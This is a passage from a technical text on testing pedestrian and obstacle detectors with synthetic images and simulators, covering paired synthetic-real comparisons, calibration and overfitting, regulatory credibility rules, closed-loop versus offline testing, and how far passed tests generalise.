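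Even so, failures on the synthetic images help predict failures on the real ones. When the detector misses the child in the synthetic image, it misses the real child in 40% of cases, compared with 3 of 70, or 4%, when it finds the child in the synthetic image. The developers could use synthetic failures to decide which real situations to stage or look for, much as the aircraft team did with the hovering drone.

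Some disagreement between a detector's results on rendered images and photographs is unavoidable, because the detector can also give different results on two photographs of the same scene. Testers can measure this variation by taking a second photograph a moment later and comparing the detector's results on the two. If the result changes in 5 of 100 pairs, testers can't reasonably expect much less disagreement between rendered images and photographs.

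Testers who start with synthetic failures, as the aircraft team did, can estimate only what percentage of those failures also occur on real images. If they start with known real failures and recreate them in synthetic images, they can estimate only what percentage the test finds. To estimate both percentages, they need to choose the scenes without looking at the results. They need many scenes when failures are rare, so it makes sense to choose difficult ones from the hazard list.

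The method is weakest for the situations testers most want to generate, such as a child in the last half-second before a collision, because nobody has real photographs of them. A dummy on a test track can replace the child, but it may not move or reflect light like a real child.

### Experiments with copied scenes

For *Virtual KITTI* (2016), Gaidon and colleagues rebuilt five driving videos from the KITTI dataset in a game engine. They ran tracking programs on the originals and the copies, and concluded that networks trained on real images behaved similarly on both. This was encouraging, but similar tracking scores don't establish that a program loses the same cars in both versions.

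In 2021, Leclerc, Salman and colleagues checked individual results from *3DB*, a tool that renders objects to find the weaknesses of image classifiers. They photographed real objects in a room in the same poses as in their renders. For most poses, the classifier was either right on both the render and the photo or wrong on both. Starting from a render lets testers choose a pose because it causes a failure. However, a street in the rain is much harder to recreate than a household object in a room.

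Cheng and colleagues selected 90 varied photographs from KITTI and made four synthetic versions of each:

- **Simulator style:** a program gave the photograph the look of images from CARLA, a driving simulator.
- **Edges:** the image generator ControlNet redrew the scene from the outlines in the photograph.
- **Depth:** ControlNet redrew the scene from a depth map.
- **Description:** ChatGPT described the photograph in words, and DALL-E 3 drew a new image from the description.

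They ran three widely available object detectors, FCOS, Faster R-CNN and SSD300, on the images. For the first three versions, they counted the safety-relevant objects that a detector found in only one image of a pair. In one example with six nearby cars, the detector found two cars only in the synthetic image and another only in the photograph, giving a count of three.

The researchers also adjusted the contrast, brightness and sharpness of the synthetic images. Each setting took one of five values from 0.8 to 1.2, giving 125 combinations. The table shows the number of disagreements for the best and worst combinations.

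| Synthetic version | FCOS | Faster R-CNN | SSD300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator style | 105–123 | 215–244 | 105–130 |
| Edges | 216–231 | 475–512 | 107–117 |
| Depth | 230–240 | 592–610 | 240–256 |

The choice of generator mattered more than the adjustment. For FCOS, the best depth version had more than twice as many disagreements as the best simulator-style version. But the ranking depended partly on the detector, since the edge version was almost as good as the simulator-style version for SSD300 and far worse for the other two detectors.

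Even the lowest count, 105, is more than one disagreement per image. This is discouraging, because all three generators started from the photograph or from information extracted from it. A renderer also has to reproduce the positions, shapes and materials. But it doesn't invent or leave out objects as an image generator can, so these counts don't predict how well rendered copies would do.

DALL-E 3 couldn't reliably draw the right number of vehicles in the right places from the text descriptions, so there was often no matching car to compare. Cheng and colleagues had to label these images by hand and compare the overall share of nearby objects that the detectors missed. Text descriptions are therefore a poor basis for a paired check, even if the images look realistic.

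The definition of "safety-relevant" also needs work. The study ignores objects that cover only a small area of the image, on the assumption that they are far away. Cheng and colleagues call this an oversimplification. This rule would exclude a child 10 m ahead if a parked car hid everything but the child's head. For the pedestrian detector, testers should judge safety relevance by the pedestrian's true distance and direction of movement, which they know from the scene description.

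### Adjusting the images without fooling oneself

Cheng and colleagues call their adjustment of contrast, brightness and sharpness calibration. They treat the generator as a black box, pass its images through a filter and look for the setting that minimises

total loss = sum over all pairs of difference(result on the photograph, result on the adjusted image)

The difference for each pair can be 0 or 1, or the number of objects on which the results disagree. The method changes only the images, not the detector.

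The best setting reduced disagreements by 3% to 19% compared with the worst one. The 125 combinations included the unadjusted images, so the improvement over those can't be larger. The best setting varied with the detector and the kind of fidelity. For SSD300 on the simulator-style images, the best brightness was 0.9 for safety-aware fidelity and 1.2 for output value fidelity. Developers would therefore have to repeat the calibration for a new detector, and probably after retraining an existing one.

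Testers who calibrate synthetic images on the detector's results may adjust the images until an inconvenient failure disappears. The haze in the aircraft test raised the same concern. In the example of 100 pairs, suppose the testers increase the contrast of the synthetic images until the detector finds all 18 children it had missed only in those images. The higher contrast also lets it find 6 of the 12 children it had missed in both versions, although it still misses those 6 in the real images.

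| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Missed in both images | 12 | 6 |
| Missed only in the synthetic image | 18 | 0 |
| Missed only in the photograph | 3 | 9 |
| Total disagreements | 21 | 9 |
| Synthetic failures that are real | 40% | 100% |
| Real failures found | 80% | 40% |

The number of disagreements has fallen by more than half, and every remaining failure on synthetic images also occurs on real ones. But the test now misses nine real failures instead of three. If the testers count every disagreement equally, they would choose the new setting. If they count a missed real failure five times as heavily as a false one, the loss rises from 33 to 45, and they keep the old setting. They should choose this weight before the calibration, based on the consequences of each kind of error.

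A setting can also look good by chance. If all 125 settings were equally good, with 21 disagreements per 100 pairs on average, and their results varied independently, the luckiest would have only about 11. Results from the same scenes don't vary independently, so the real effect of chance is smaller, but it can still be larger than the improvement the testers are looking for.

The remedy is to calibrate on one set of pairs and check the result on another. If the best setting reduces the disagreements from 21 to 12 on 100 calibration pairs, but only from 21 to 19 on 100 new pairs, the testers should report 19. They should also split the pairs by location or journey, so that neighbouring frames don't end up in different sets. If they change the setting in response to the second set, they need a third set to check the new setting.

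Cheng and colleagues used the same 90 scenes to choose the settings and report the results. They acknowledge that they assume the calibration will carry over to new scenes, and they plan to test this with separate sets. So far, the experiment shows that calibration can reduce disagreements on known scenes, but it doesn't show whether calibration makes a generator more reliable on scenes without photographs.

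Calibrating on measurements that don't involve the detector is often safer. The testers can set the noise from pictures of a grey card and the haze from the recorded visibility. The paired check then remains an independent test, because nobody has used its results to adjust the images.

*Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (2026) applies a similar idea to roadside laser scanners. The researchers trained a detector on a digital twin, a virtual copy of a particular site, and then applied it to data from the real site. Four differences decided the score:

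- The twin contained no walking pedestrians.
- Its frames had about 220,000 measured points, while the test frames had 50,000.
- Its objects were smaller and had fewer points than real ones, and their boxes were tighter than the real labels.
- One twin was offset from the real sensor's coordinate system.

The researchers corrected the twin using statistics from real labels and unlabelled real frames, and left the detector unchanged. They were studying training, but the same four differences could also invalidate a test. The tighter boxes and the offset are unrelated to how realistic the data look, so testers should rule out such differences before adjusting the contrast or haze.

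### What training results can and can't tell testers

Much recent research instead measures how much worse a detector performs on real images if it was trained on synthetic ones. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) attributes this gap to differences in the objects' appearance, the environment, the sensor, the background and the composition of the scene. The same differences may explain why a detector fails on only one image of a synthetic-real pair.

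The gap between synthetic and real images can be fairly small. *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) generates driving images from a digital twin of a region. Replacing a tenth of the real training images with generated ones barely changed the mean average precision (37.67% compared with 37.59%). Two camera-based detectors trained without any real images from the region scored lower than when trained with them, DETR3D by 3.33 points and PETR by 6.16.

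These results make it more plausible that the generated images contain the features detectors need, but they don't show whether a detector fails on the same scenes in real and synthetic versions. The pedestrian detector would also typically be trained on photographs and tested on synthetic images, which is the reverse of the setup behind these results. A developer who wants to rely on failures found with synthetic images still needs matched pairs of real and synthetic images for the detector in question.

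### What regulators ask of virtual tests

Annex III of EU Regulation 2022/1426, which governs the approval of driving systems for fully automated vehicles, requires manufacturers to show that their virtual test tools are credible. The assessment covers how the models are managed, the team's expertise, the description of the tools and their limits, where the data comes from, and the verification and validation of the tools, including their uncertainty.

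The regulation sets no minimum agreement between simulated and real results. The manufacturer chooses a tolerance and has to justify it for the purpose of the test. It also chooses what to measure, such as detection rate or the start of braking, which the regulation gives as examples. In the example of 100 pairs before calibration, the detection rate is 70% on the synthetic images and 85% on the photographs. These rates could meet the manufacturer's tolerance even if the detector missed different children in the synthetic images than in the photographs, so an assessor should also ask for the paired results.

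Other requirements are stricter. For a vision test, the most useful are these:

- The manufacturer must keep every version of the tools that produced data for certification and be able to trace each result to its settings.
- It must be possible to repeat a simulation with random elements exactly.
- The manufacturer must identify the settings that affect the results most, for example by changing them slightly, and calibrate them by a robust procedure.
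- It must estimate how uncertain the results are, given the uncertainty in the input data, the settings and the model itself, and add safety margins where necessary.

The validation scenarios must also be enough to show that the tools perform the same way in other scenarios. Cheng and colleagues assumed this without testing it. The validation rules don't explicitly require separate data for calibration and checking, but a second set of pairs is the most direct evidence a manufacturer could offer.

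The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) has since amended the regulation, adding requirements for automated valet parking in preparation for approving such vehicles in unlimited numbers. It changes other parts of Annex III but leaves these rules on credibility as they were. A UN regulation on driver assistance systems, also available on EUR-Lex, has its own principles for assessing virtual tools.

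In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must ensure that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet strict credibility criteria. A proposal from the same month, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would have manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. François Guichard, the secretary of the responsible working party, expects the rules to take effect in January 2027, as The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports. The forum added identical rules to two international agreements. Countries in the 1958 agreement recognise each other's approvals, but the United States, Canada and China belong only to the later one, which doesn't provide for mutual recognition.

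The international standard ISO/PAS 34506:2026 sets out a common method for qualifying virtual test environments. It covers how well the environment performs, how it was developed and how testers use it. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* describes the standard as supporting the evidence that manufacturers submit under the UN rules, not replacing the rules' requirements. Its principles can also apply to ships and aircraft, so they could be relevant to a system like the aircraft detector.

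All these rules concern the whole driving system, and the vision component is only one part of it. *A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026) notes that scenario-based tests under the EU regulation evaluate the system's overall behaviour, not the mechanisms of specific components. It argues that the approval process doesn't resolve the risks but moves part of the testing onto public roads, where other road users become subjects of the experiment.

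The EU regulation at least requires manufacturers to collect evidence from those roads. They must report critical incidents without delay and show every year that the system's performance is consistent with its pre-launch assessment. Testers can make a synthetic copy of every incident in which the vision component failed. If the component missed a pedestrian on the road but detects one in the copy, they need to correct the test images as well as the component.

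## How this compares with testing perception in a simulator

All the tests so far use images that the testers fix before the component runs. If the pedestrian detector misses a child in one frame, the miss doesn't change the next frame. In a real car, the detector's output affects whether the car brakes, which changes the images its camera records next. To include this feedback, developers connect the component to a driving simulator. The simulator renders an image, the component processes it, the driving software brakes or steers, and the simulator moves the car and renders the next image from the new position. Engineers call this closed-loop or online testing, and tests on fixed images open-loop or offline testing.

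| | Fixed generated images, as in VITRO | Closed loop in a simulator |
|---|---|---|
| What testers examine | The vision component alone | The component, the software that uses its output and the vehicle's dynamics |
| How they specify a situation | A complete scene, or a sequence with fixed movements | A starting state, plus rules for how other road users behave |
| What counts as a failure | A wrong mask, box or distance | A collision, a lane departure or another broken safety rule |
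| Repeatability | Every version of the component gets identical images | A small change in the output can alter all later images |
| Cost | Render once, then run only the component | Render again for every run, and model the vehicle and traffic |
| What a result supports | Which image content causes errors | Whether the errors matter for this vehicle in the simulated situation |

Repeatability matters most when developers compare two versions of a component. With fixed images, they can list every child that the old version detected and the new one missed. In a simulator, the two versions soon make the car drive differently, and after that they receive different images.

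Computing time is easy to overlook in a simulator, because many simulators can pause until the component has finished. A slow detector then looks as good as a fast one. At 15 m/s, however, a car travels 3 m while a detector takes 0.2 seconds to process an image. Testers should therefore measure the computing time on the vehicle's own hardware and delay the detector's output in the simulation by that amount.

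### Five missed frames

Suppose a car is driving at 15 m/s (54 km/h) when a child becomes visible in its lane 21 m ahead. The camera takes ten images per second. The car brakes as soon as the detector has found the child in two successive frames, and it then needs 15 m to stop.

For the offline test, the testers render 14 frames from a car that never brakes, at distances from 21 m down to 1.5 m. Three detectors each miss the child in five of these frames, so all three score 64%. In a closed loop, the results are very different:

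- **Detector A** misses frames 3, 5, 8, 10 and 13. The car brakes at frame 2, 19.5 m from the child, and stops 4.5 m short.
- **Detector B** misses the first five frames. The car brakes at 12 m and hits the child at 24 km/h.
- **Detector C** misses frames 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. It doesn't find the child twice in succession until frame 12, so the car brakes at 4.5 m and hits the child at 45 km/h.

The pattern of the misses matters, as it did with the aircraft warnings. C's misses do the most harm because of the two-frame rule. If the software braked after a single detection, C's car would stop 6 m short of the child.

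The testers could calculate all of this from the fixed images because the car drives the same way until it brakes. Once it brakes, the fixed images no longer match what the camera would record. Frame 13 shows the child from 3 m away, but the car with detector A would still be 7.5 m away at that moment, so A's miss in frame 13 is an error on an image its car would never record.

Simulating the car's motion adds another source of error. On a wet road, where the car might need 22.5 m to stop, detector A's car would hit the child at about 20 km/h with the same detections. If the simulator uses the wrong friction, the verdict on the detector can be wrong even if every image is perfect. Cheng and colleagues treat the accuracy of such motion separately from the fidelity of a single image.

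### Steering errors that add up

A network that steers the car affects every image after the first, so fixed images are a poorer guide to how it will drive. In *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019) measured how often offline tests, which use fixed images, disagree with online tests, in which the network drives. They generated 50 random scenarios in the commercial simulator PreScan and used each one to test two publicly available networks, Autumn and Chauffeur, both offline and online. Both networks turn camera images directly into steering angles.

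A network passed offline if its average steering error was below 2.5 degrees, and online if the car stayed within about a metre of the centre of its lane. The verdicts differed in 44% of the scenarios for Autumn and 34% for Chauffeur, and each time the network passed offline and failed online. In one scenario, the error was below one degree in every image, yet the car drifted more than 1.5 m from the centre.

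The offline limit helps to explain this. The researchers calculated it as the error that would move a car one metre sideways in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h. By the same simple geometry, a constant error of one degree would move the car 1.5 m in about ten seconds. Errors of one degree that alternate between left and right would largely cancel out, but their average absolute error would be the same. Testers who are limited to fixed images should therefore also report the average with its sign, which reveals a consistent error to one side.

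In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021), the same group added a network called Komanda and used 90 scenarios, enough to cover every pair of values of the 32 scene attributes. The offline and online verdicts differed in 46% of the scenarios for Autumn, 63% for Chauffeur and 60% for Komanda. This time, a network failed offline but passed online in two cases, though both were close to the limits and the road was too short for the car to drift any further.

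Online testing was slow. A single simulation took up to 20–30 minutes, and the whole study, with more than 700 scenarios, took about 350 hours. The researchers therefore looked for rules that would identify scenarios where the offline result was good enough, such as those on straight roads. The best rule for predicting whether offline and online results would agree was right only about 71% of the time, so they found no safe way to skip simulations.

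The disagreement rates depend partly on how badly these networks drove. Autumn failed 76 of the 90 scenarios online, so a test that simply marked every scenario as a failure would have matched the simulator's result in 84% of them. The study is good evidence that small steering errors can add up unnoticed, but its percentages don't apply to a pedestrian detector. A detector's box affects the car only through the braking software, which may filter out a single error or, as with detector C, make it worse.

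### Scenic

Scenic (Fremont, Yue and colleagues, 2018) is a programming language for describing the scenes in such tests. It defines a scenario as a probability distribution over scenes. One line of code can place a car 20 to 40 m ahead of the camera and up to 10 m to either side, and another can turn it by up to 5 degrees from the direction of the road. Whatever the user leaves out, such as the car's model or colour, comes from default distributions. The user can also add hard constraints, which every scene must satisfy, and soft ones, which need to hold only with a certain probability.

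This closely resembles VITRO's domain model, which has object classes, ranges and relation rules. The main difference is that a Scenic program also specifies how likely each scene is. VITRO spreads its tests evenly over the permitted range, whereas a Scenic user can make rain as rare as it is on real roads.

Scenic first removes parts of the map where the objects can't fit, so that it has to discard fewer random scenes. In the researchers' experiments, this could cut the number of attempts to a third or less, and reasonable scenarios needed at most several hundred attempts, which took a few seconds.

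Fremont and colleagues used Scenic to test squeezeDet, a neural network that detects cars. They trained it on 4,000 images from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* and tested it on new images from the same game:

- In general scenes, its precision was 83.1% and its recall 92.6%.
- At noon in sunshine, they were 85.7% and 94.3%.
- At midnight in rain, they were 72.8% and 92.8%.

Rainy nights caused many more false detections but hardly any more missed cars. Because the test changed the time of day and the weather together, it can't show whether darkness or rain caused the increase. Two further sets, one with dry nights and one with rainy days, would have separated the two effects.

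The researchers also investigated one image in which the network mistook a single car for three. They changed the scene in several ways and generated 150 variants for each type of change. Precision was only 50.5% when they varied the background, so the background was not the main cause of the failure. It was 80.3% when they varied the car's model and colour. Further variants suggested that the network performed poorly on cars close to the camera. When the researchers replaced a tenth of the training images with scenes of close cars, precision on general scenes rose from 82.9% to 87.4%, while recall fell from 92.7% to 91.6%. Replacing the same number with cropped, mirrored and blurred copies of the failed image lowered precision to 78.7%.

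All of these were offline tests on still images. *A Customizable Dynamic Scenario Modeling and Data Generation Platform for Autonomous Driving* (2020) describes a later version of the language that adds behaviours that react during a run. In its example, a badly parked car pulls out once the tested car comes within a set distance. *David vs. Goliath* (2025) shows a similar program, written for the open-source simulator CARLA, in which a car follows its lane and brakes if something is in the way.

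Triggers of this kind matter in a closed loop. Having the child start running when the car is 21 m away tests every version of the detector in the same emergency. With a fixed delay of three seconds, a car driving slightly slower may never get into danger, and the test will pass even if the detector is faulty.

### Searching for failures

A closed-loop run also produces a number that can guide a search, such as the smallest distance between the car and the child. If the car stops 4.5 m short, an optimiser can change the child's speed or starting point, rerun the simulation and keep any change that reduces the gap, until the car hits the child. *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021) applies this idea to Apollo, Baidu's driving software. The search starts with a pedestrian's path through predefined points and shifts those points to find paths that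 make the system fail.

A search can work without a closed loop, and *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* applies one to still scenes. It also compares the failures with recreated real scenes. Because two failing scenes may differ only in the angle of a piece of luggage, it measures how varied the failures are.

A search explores the domain unevenly, unlike sampling for coverage. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that searches tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or most severe one.

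The number of failures found also depends on how good the search is. In *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), the Foresee method raised the failure rate of the driving system Transfuser by 37% compared with random testing and by 21% compared with another method. Transfuser was the same in every test, so these figures don't measure its failure rate on the road.

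Testers can calculate a failure rate from deliberately difficult tests if they know how likely each test was. The method is called importance sampling:

failure rate = (1/N) × sum over all failed tests of (probability in service / probability in the test)

Suppose a child steps out close to the car in 2% of scenes in service, but testers draw half of their 1,000 scenes from this group. The detector fails in 100 of the 500 close scenes and in 5 of the 500 others, a raw failure rate of 10.5%. To estimate the rate in service, testers weight each failure in a close scene by 0.02/0.5, or 0.04, and each of the others by 0.98/0.5, or 1.96. The weighted failures add up to 4 + 9.8 = 13.8 per 1,000 scenes, or about 1.4%, and the five failures in the other scenes contribute 9.8 of that total.

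An ordinary optimiser doesn't provide these weights, because it chooses each test based on earlier results and may never sample some parts of the domain. Evenly spread tests are easier to weight if the testers know how often each situation occurs in service.

Whether it helps to depart from the real distribution of scenarios depends on which types of scenario have faults. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) compares giving every type the same number of tests with testing each in proportion to how often it occurs in real driving. With 20 types, equal allocation gives each 5% of the tests. If only one type is faulty and it makes up 1% of real driving, it gets five times as many tests as it would under proportional allocation, but if it makes up 30%, it gets only a sixth as many.

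### Built, reconstructed and generated worlds

Only some driving simulators can test vision. Others, such as Waymax, represent traffic with abstract graphics or no graphics at all, which suits training driving software. Simulators with realistic camera images get them in three ways, and the ground truth is more reliable in some than in others.

CARLA and PreScan render streets, cars and people modelled by artists. The ground truth comes from the scene, as in VITRO, and can contain the same errors, such as a mask that belongs to the previous frame. Timing needs special care because the simulated world keeps moving while the component computes. If the test software compares the detector's box with a child's position at the time the box arrives, instead of the time the camera took the image, a correct box will look wrong.

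**Worlds reconstructed from recorded drives.** NVIDIA's NuRec fits a 3D scene to videos from a real drive using Gaussian splatting, which represents surfaces as many small, soft-edged, partly transparent blobs. Developers can then change the car's path and render what its cameras would have seen. *From Virtual Environments to Real-World Trials* (2026) lists similar tools from aiSim, Applied Intuition and Waabi.

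The blobs carry colours but no reliable object labels, so the ground truth usually comes from boxes that people or detection software added to the recording. If the software missed a cyclist, the cyclist appears in the new images without a label, and a detector that finds the cyclist seems to raise a false alarm. Image errors also become more likely as the car moves farther from its recorded path. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) reports blur, ghosting, missing areas and floating shapes, and its measure of video realism gets sharply worse with distance from the path.

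Such flaws can change a test's result. *RECAST* (2026) ran the same planning software against another car that cut in, approached head-on or stood still, and the results depended on how the simulator rendered that car. A failure in a reconstructed scene may therefore come from the rendering rather than the planning software. Reconstruction can still improve on a purely artificial world. *Cam2Sim* (2026) converts recordings into CARLA scenarios and renders them with Gaussian splatting. The resulting images brought a camera-based driving network's behavior closer to its real-world behavior than CARLA's own images did, though the evaluation covers only one urban scenario.

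**Worlds generated by video models.** OmniDreams is a neural network that generates the camera images while the simulation runs. It receives a first image, a text description of the weather and light, and a map with lane lines and a box for every road user. When the car brakes or steers, the simulator updates the map and the network generates the next frames. The network can show things that are hard to model or reconstruct, such as a storm or a mattress on a car roof.

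The boxes and lanes on the map serve as ground truth, but as with images generated from masks, the network may not draw everything they mark. NVIDIA checks this by running existing detectors on the videos. One detector reached an average precision of 0.40 for vehicles, by a measure that tolerates some error in distance. Without the same detector's score on the real recordings, readers can't tell how much of the error comes from the detector and how much from cars that the network drew badly. People would have to check at least a sample of the images before using the boxes to score a vision component.

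The opposite error can also occur, where an object appears in the video but has no box, so a detector that correctly finds it is marked as raising a false alarm. This can happen with one variant that NVIDIA trained with some of the boxes removed, so that it could animate an unusual animal or object added to the first image. In *ZYT-World* (2026), the training boxes come from the perception software of ordinary cars, so some are missing, some mark objects that aren't there, and some jitter. A network that learns to tolerate these errors may also follow correct boxes less exactly.

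Generated worlds have further problems in a closed loop. In NVIDIA's comparison, the driving software could make a new decision only every 533 milliseconds, because the network generates frames in batches. At 15 m/s, the car travels 8 m in that time, more than the 7.5 m that separates the braking points of detectors A and B. The images also deteriorate during a run: even with the better of two training methods, the distance between the visual features of generated and real videos rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds of 20-second runs to 268.4 in the last five.

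NVIDIA ran four versions of driving software on 501 scenes, once with images from NuRec and once with images from OmniDreams, and the versions ranked in the same order by number of incidents both times. This is encouraging, but three of the four were the same software with four, two or one cameras, which should be easy to rank, and the fourth was derived from OmniDreams. The reference, NuRec, was also a reconstruction rather than real driving, and NVIDIA counted incidents only within 4 m of the recorded path.

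OmniDreams normally gets the movements of other road users from the simulator. Other video models generate these movements themselves and can make them too safe. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) gave two such models, Vista and GEM, images from up to two seconds before real crashes. The models often generated a future without a collision, probably because almost all the driving videos in their training data end safely.

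*DriveOddsBench* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether generated futures are at least as varied as real ones. It gave eleven models 200 recorded driving situations, generated 16 futures for each, and measured quantities such as the distance to the car in front. If the futures followed the real odds, the real value would be equally likely to take any of the 17 positions when ranked with the 16 generated values, so it would fall outside their range in 2 of 17 cases, or 11.8%. It fell outside in 28% to 61% of cases, depending on the model. In one example, the car in front braked in reality but in none of the 16 futures. A failure rate measured in such a model therefore can't be taken as the rate on the road.

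### Which test to run

The choice between fixed test images and a simulator depends first on whether the component's output can change its next image. In the inspection system for falling parts, it can't, because the part falls the same way whatever the software outputs, so fixed images are enough. Fixed images are also better for finding out which hazards cause errors, or for comparing two versions of a detector. A network that steers needs closed-loop testing from early on, as does any requirement about the vehicle, such as stopping before it reaches a child.

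A pedestrian detector that triggers the brakes needs to be tested both on fixed images and in a simulator. Testers can use the fixed images to find scenes in which it misses children, then run those scenes in the simulator to see whether the car still stops in time. They should save every image from these runs with its ground truth and score the detector on it, because the car can avoid a child that the detector missed. It may have braked for a parked car, or the child may have run clear. Testers then add the images with missed children to the fixed set, so they can test the next version of the detector on the same images.

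The aircraft detector would also need both, since the finished system is meant to steer the plane. AIT's poster *VITRO* listed closed-loop testing as future work in 2016, along with monitoring coverage during a run, directing the tests towards uncovered situations, and running in real time.

For the simulator runs, an artist-built world is the safest source of labels, and a reconstructed one is useful near the recorded path. Generated video is best used only to suggest failures that nobody had thought of. Testers should then rebuild those scenes in a simulator with reliable labels, or stage them on a test track, before they attribute a failure to the detector.

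## What a passed test shows about a learned component

Suppose the pedestrian detector is a neural network, and it finds the child in all 300 images of a generated test. Its developers would like to conclude that it will also find children on real roads in the specified conditions. That conclusion depends on three assumptions:

- The hazards in the test are the ones that cause failures on the road.
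- Between the tested scenes, the detector behaves much as it does in them.
- The detector recognises children by the same cues in rendered images as in real ones.

Engineers can often check such assumptions in a hand-written algorithm by reading the code. For example, the size limit in the aircraft detector's noise filter showed that the detector would miss small geese in any image, tested or not. A network such as ResNet-50 has about 25 million learned weights, and no single weight is a size limit that engineers could read in the same way.

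Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023), in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, analyse the layers of a trained network and divide all possible images into classes according to how the network processes them. They then use statistical tests based on these classes to estimate how often the network is wrong. They argue that testers need to know the network's internals to justify a claim that their tests cover the whole network. But the classes are based on the network's calculations rather than on features of the scene, such as the weather or the child's clothing, so an engineer can't tell from them alone which scenes are safe.

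### Hazards outside the test

No hazard list is complete, so a pass is worth more if success on the listed hazards carries over to others. Early experiments suggested that it often doesn't. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained copies of ResNet-50 on distorted pictures from 16 categories, such as dogs and cars. Networks trained on a single distortion beat human observers on that distortion by a large margin. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise did no better than guessing (6.25% accuracy) on uniform noise, even though the two look much alike to people. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, while uniform noise changes every pixel by a random amount.

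The researchers then trained two networks on eight kinds of image each, leaving out one of the two kinds of noise. Both networks reached high accuracy on all eight kinds, but only about 11–14% on the noise left out of their training. A network trained on that noise scored over 70%. A tester would have learned almost nothing about accuracy on the omitted noise from passes on the other eight kinds.

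Training on one effect does sometimes help with another. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, investigated when this happens. They trained networks on small images with 512 combinations of nine simple edits, such as shifting the image or changing its colours, and tested them on 15 corruptions. For each combination and corruption, they calculated

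distance = smallest value, over many sampled edits a, of ‖f(a) − average f(c)‖

Here f(a) is the average change that edit a causes in a network's internal features, and f(c) is the average change caused by one version, c, of the corruption. The distance is small if at least one training edit has nearly the same effect as the corruption. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, a smaller distance went with fewer errors (rank correlation above 0.6).

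Overlaying shifted copies of a picture produces something like motion blur. Networks trained on such pictures did much better under motion blur, although their training had not included it. A test can therefore depend on the training even when the training data leaves out the tested corruptions. Mintun and colleagues also tested networks on new corruptions chosen to be unlike the usual ones. Training methods designed for robustness did significantly worse on these, though some still beat ordinary training.

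Real photographs vary in ways that no corruption imitates. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, ran 204 classifiers under 213 test conditions. One of these was ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs for which researchers had repeated the original ImageNet procedure. More accurate networks usually do better on any test, so the researchers corrected for this:

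effective robustness = accuracy on the new images − accuracy expected from the standard test score

Networks with high effective robustness to corruptions had little advantage on ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24, so one measure accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only approach that helped on several sets of real images, and at best it reduced the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 only from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points.

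However, a fog test only needs to predict performance in fog, which ImageNetV2 wasn't designed to measure. Some corruptions are also better predictors than others. Taori and colleagues found that brightness and Gaussian blur were more closely related to differences between datasets than most other corruptions were. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) describes a method for selecting corruptions that predict robustness on natural images better than existing benchmarks do.

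A passed test supports a claim about the tested hazard and, to some extent, about hazards that affect the network in a similar way. To find out how far the result carries over to other hazards, testers can keep one hazard out of training and development and use it only in the final test.

These studies used networks that are now old. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) describes how a follow-up to the 2018 experiments tested 52 networks, including the best of 2021. The LAION-C results from 2025 show that the best networks can handle unfamiliar distortions about as well as people, but you can't identify those networks from a good score on ImageNet-C.

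Li and colleagues also measured how closely each benchmark resembles training images from the web, using the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the features of two sets of images. ImageNet-C was closer to the LAION web images, at a distance of about 40, than LAION-C, at about 70. Passing a test on an effect that is common in the training data, such as fog, therefore provides little evidence about how a component will handle a hazard that is missing from both the list and the training data.

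### Gaps between the tested scenes

Three hundred scenes are few for a domain with many parameters. Splitting the range of each of ten parameters into a low and a high half gives 1,024 combinations, so at least 724 of them contain no test. A network's answer can also change abruptly between two very similar images, as adversarial examples show. Sahu and Carlan (2024) warn in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* that a component's behavior at untested points is not guaranteed.

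In practice, average performance often changes gradually as an effect gets stronger, which makes it fairly predictable. *TestifAI* provides some evidence of this. For each of five networks, it fitted a prediction model to 91 settings with at most two effects and used it to predict accuracy in the other 125, which combined three effects. Over 90% of the predictions for all 216 settings were within 10 percentage points of the measured accuracy. This figure includes the 91 settings used to fit the model, so as many as one in six predictions for new settings may have been further off. Where all three effects were strong, the predicted average was wrong by up to 11 points.

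Because these are averages over many images, interpolation can support a claim such as "the detector finds about 93% of children when visibility is between 150 and 200 m", but not the claim that it will find a particular child.

Testers can check how predictable their own component is by setting aside a tenth of the test points, predicting the results there from the rest, and comparing the predictions with the actual results. Where the predictions are poor, the component needs more tests.

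Sahu and Carlan recommend handling untested inputs with a runtime monitor that detects unfamiliar images and restricts the component's output. They suggest measuring the remaining risk by the failures that get past the monitor. The monitor needs its own tests, because one that rejects every foggy image would make the component useless in fog.

### Different cues in rendered images

A detector can pass a test on synthetic images for the wrong reason. Suppose a renderer gives every pedestrian a slightly sharper outline than the background, and the developers used the same renderer for some of the training images. The detector could learn to look for sharp outlines, find every pedestrian in the test, and miss pedestrians in real images.

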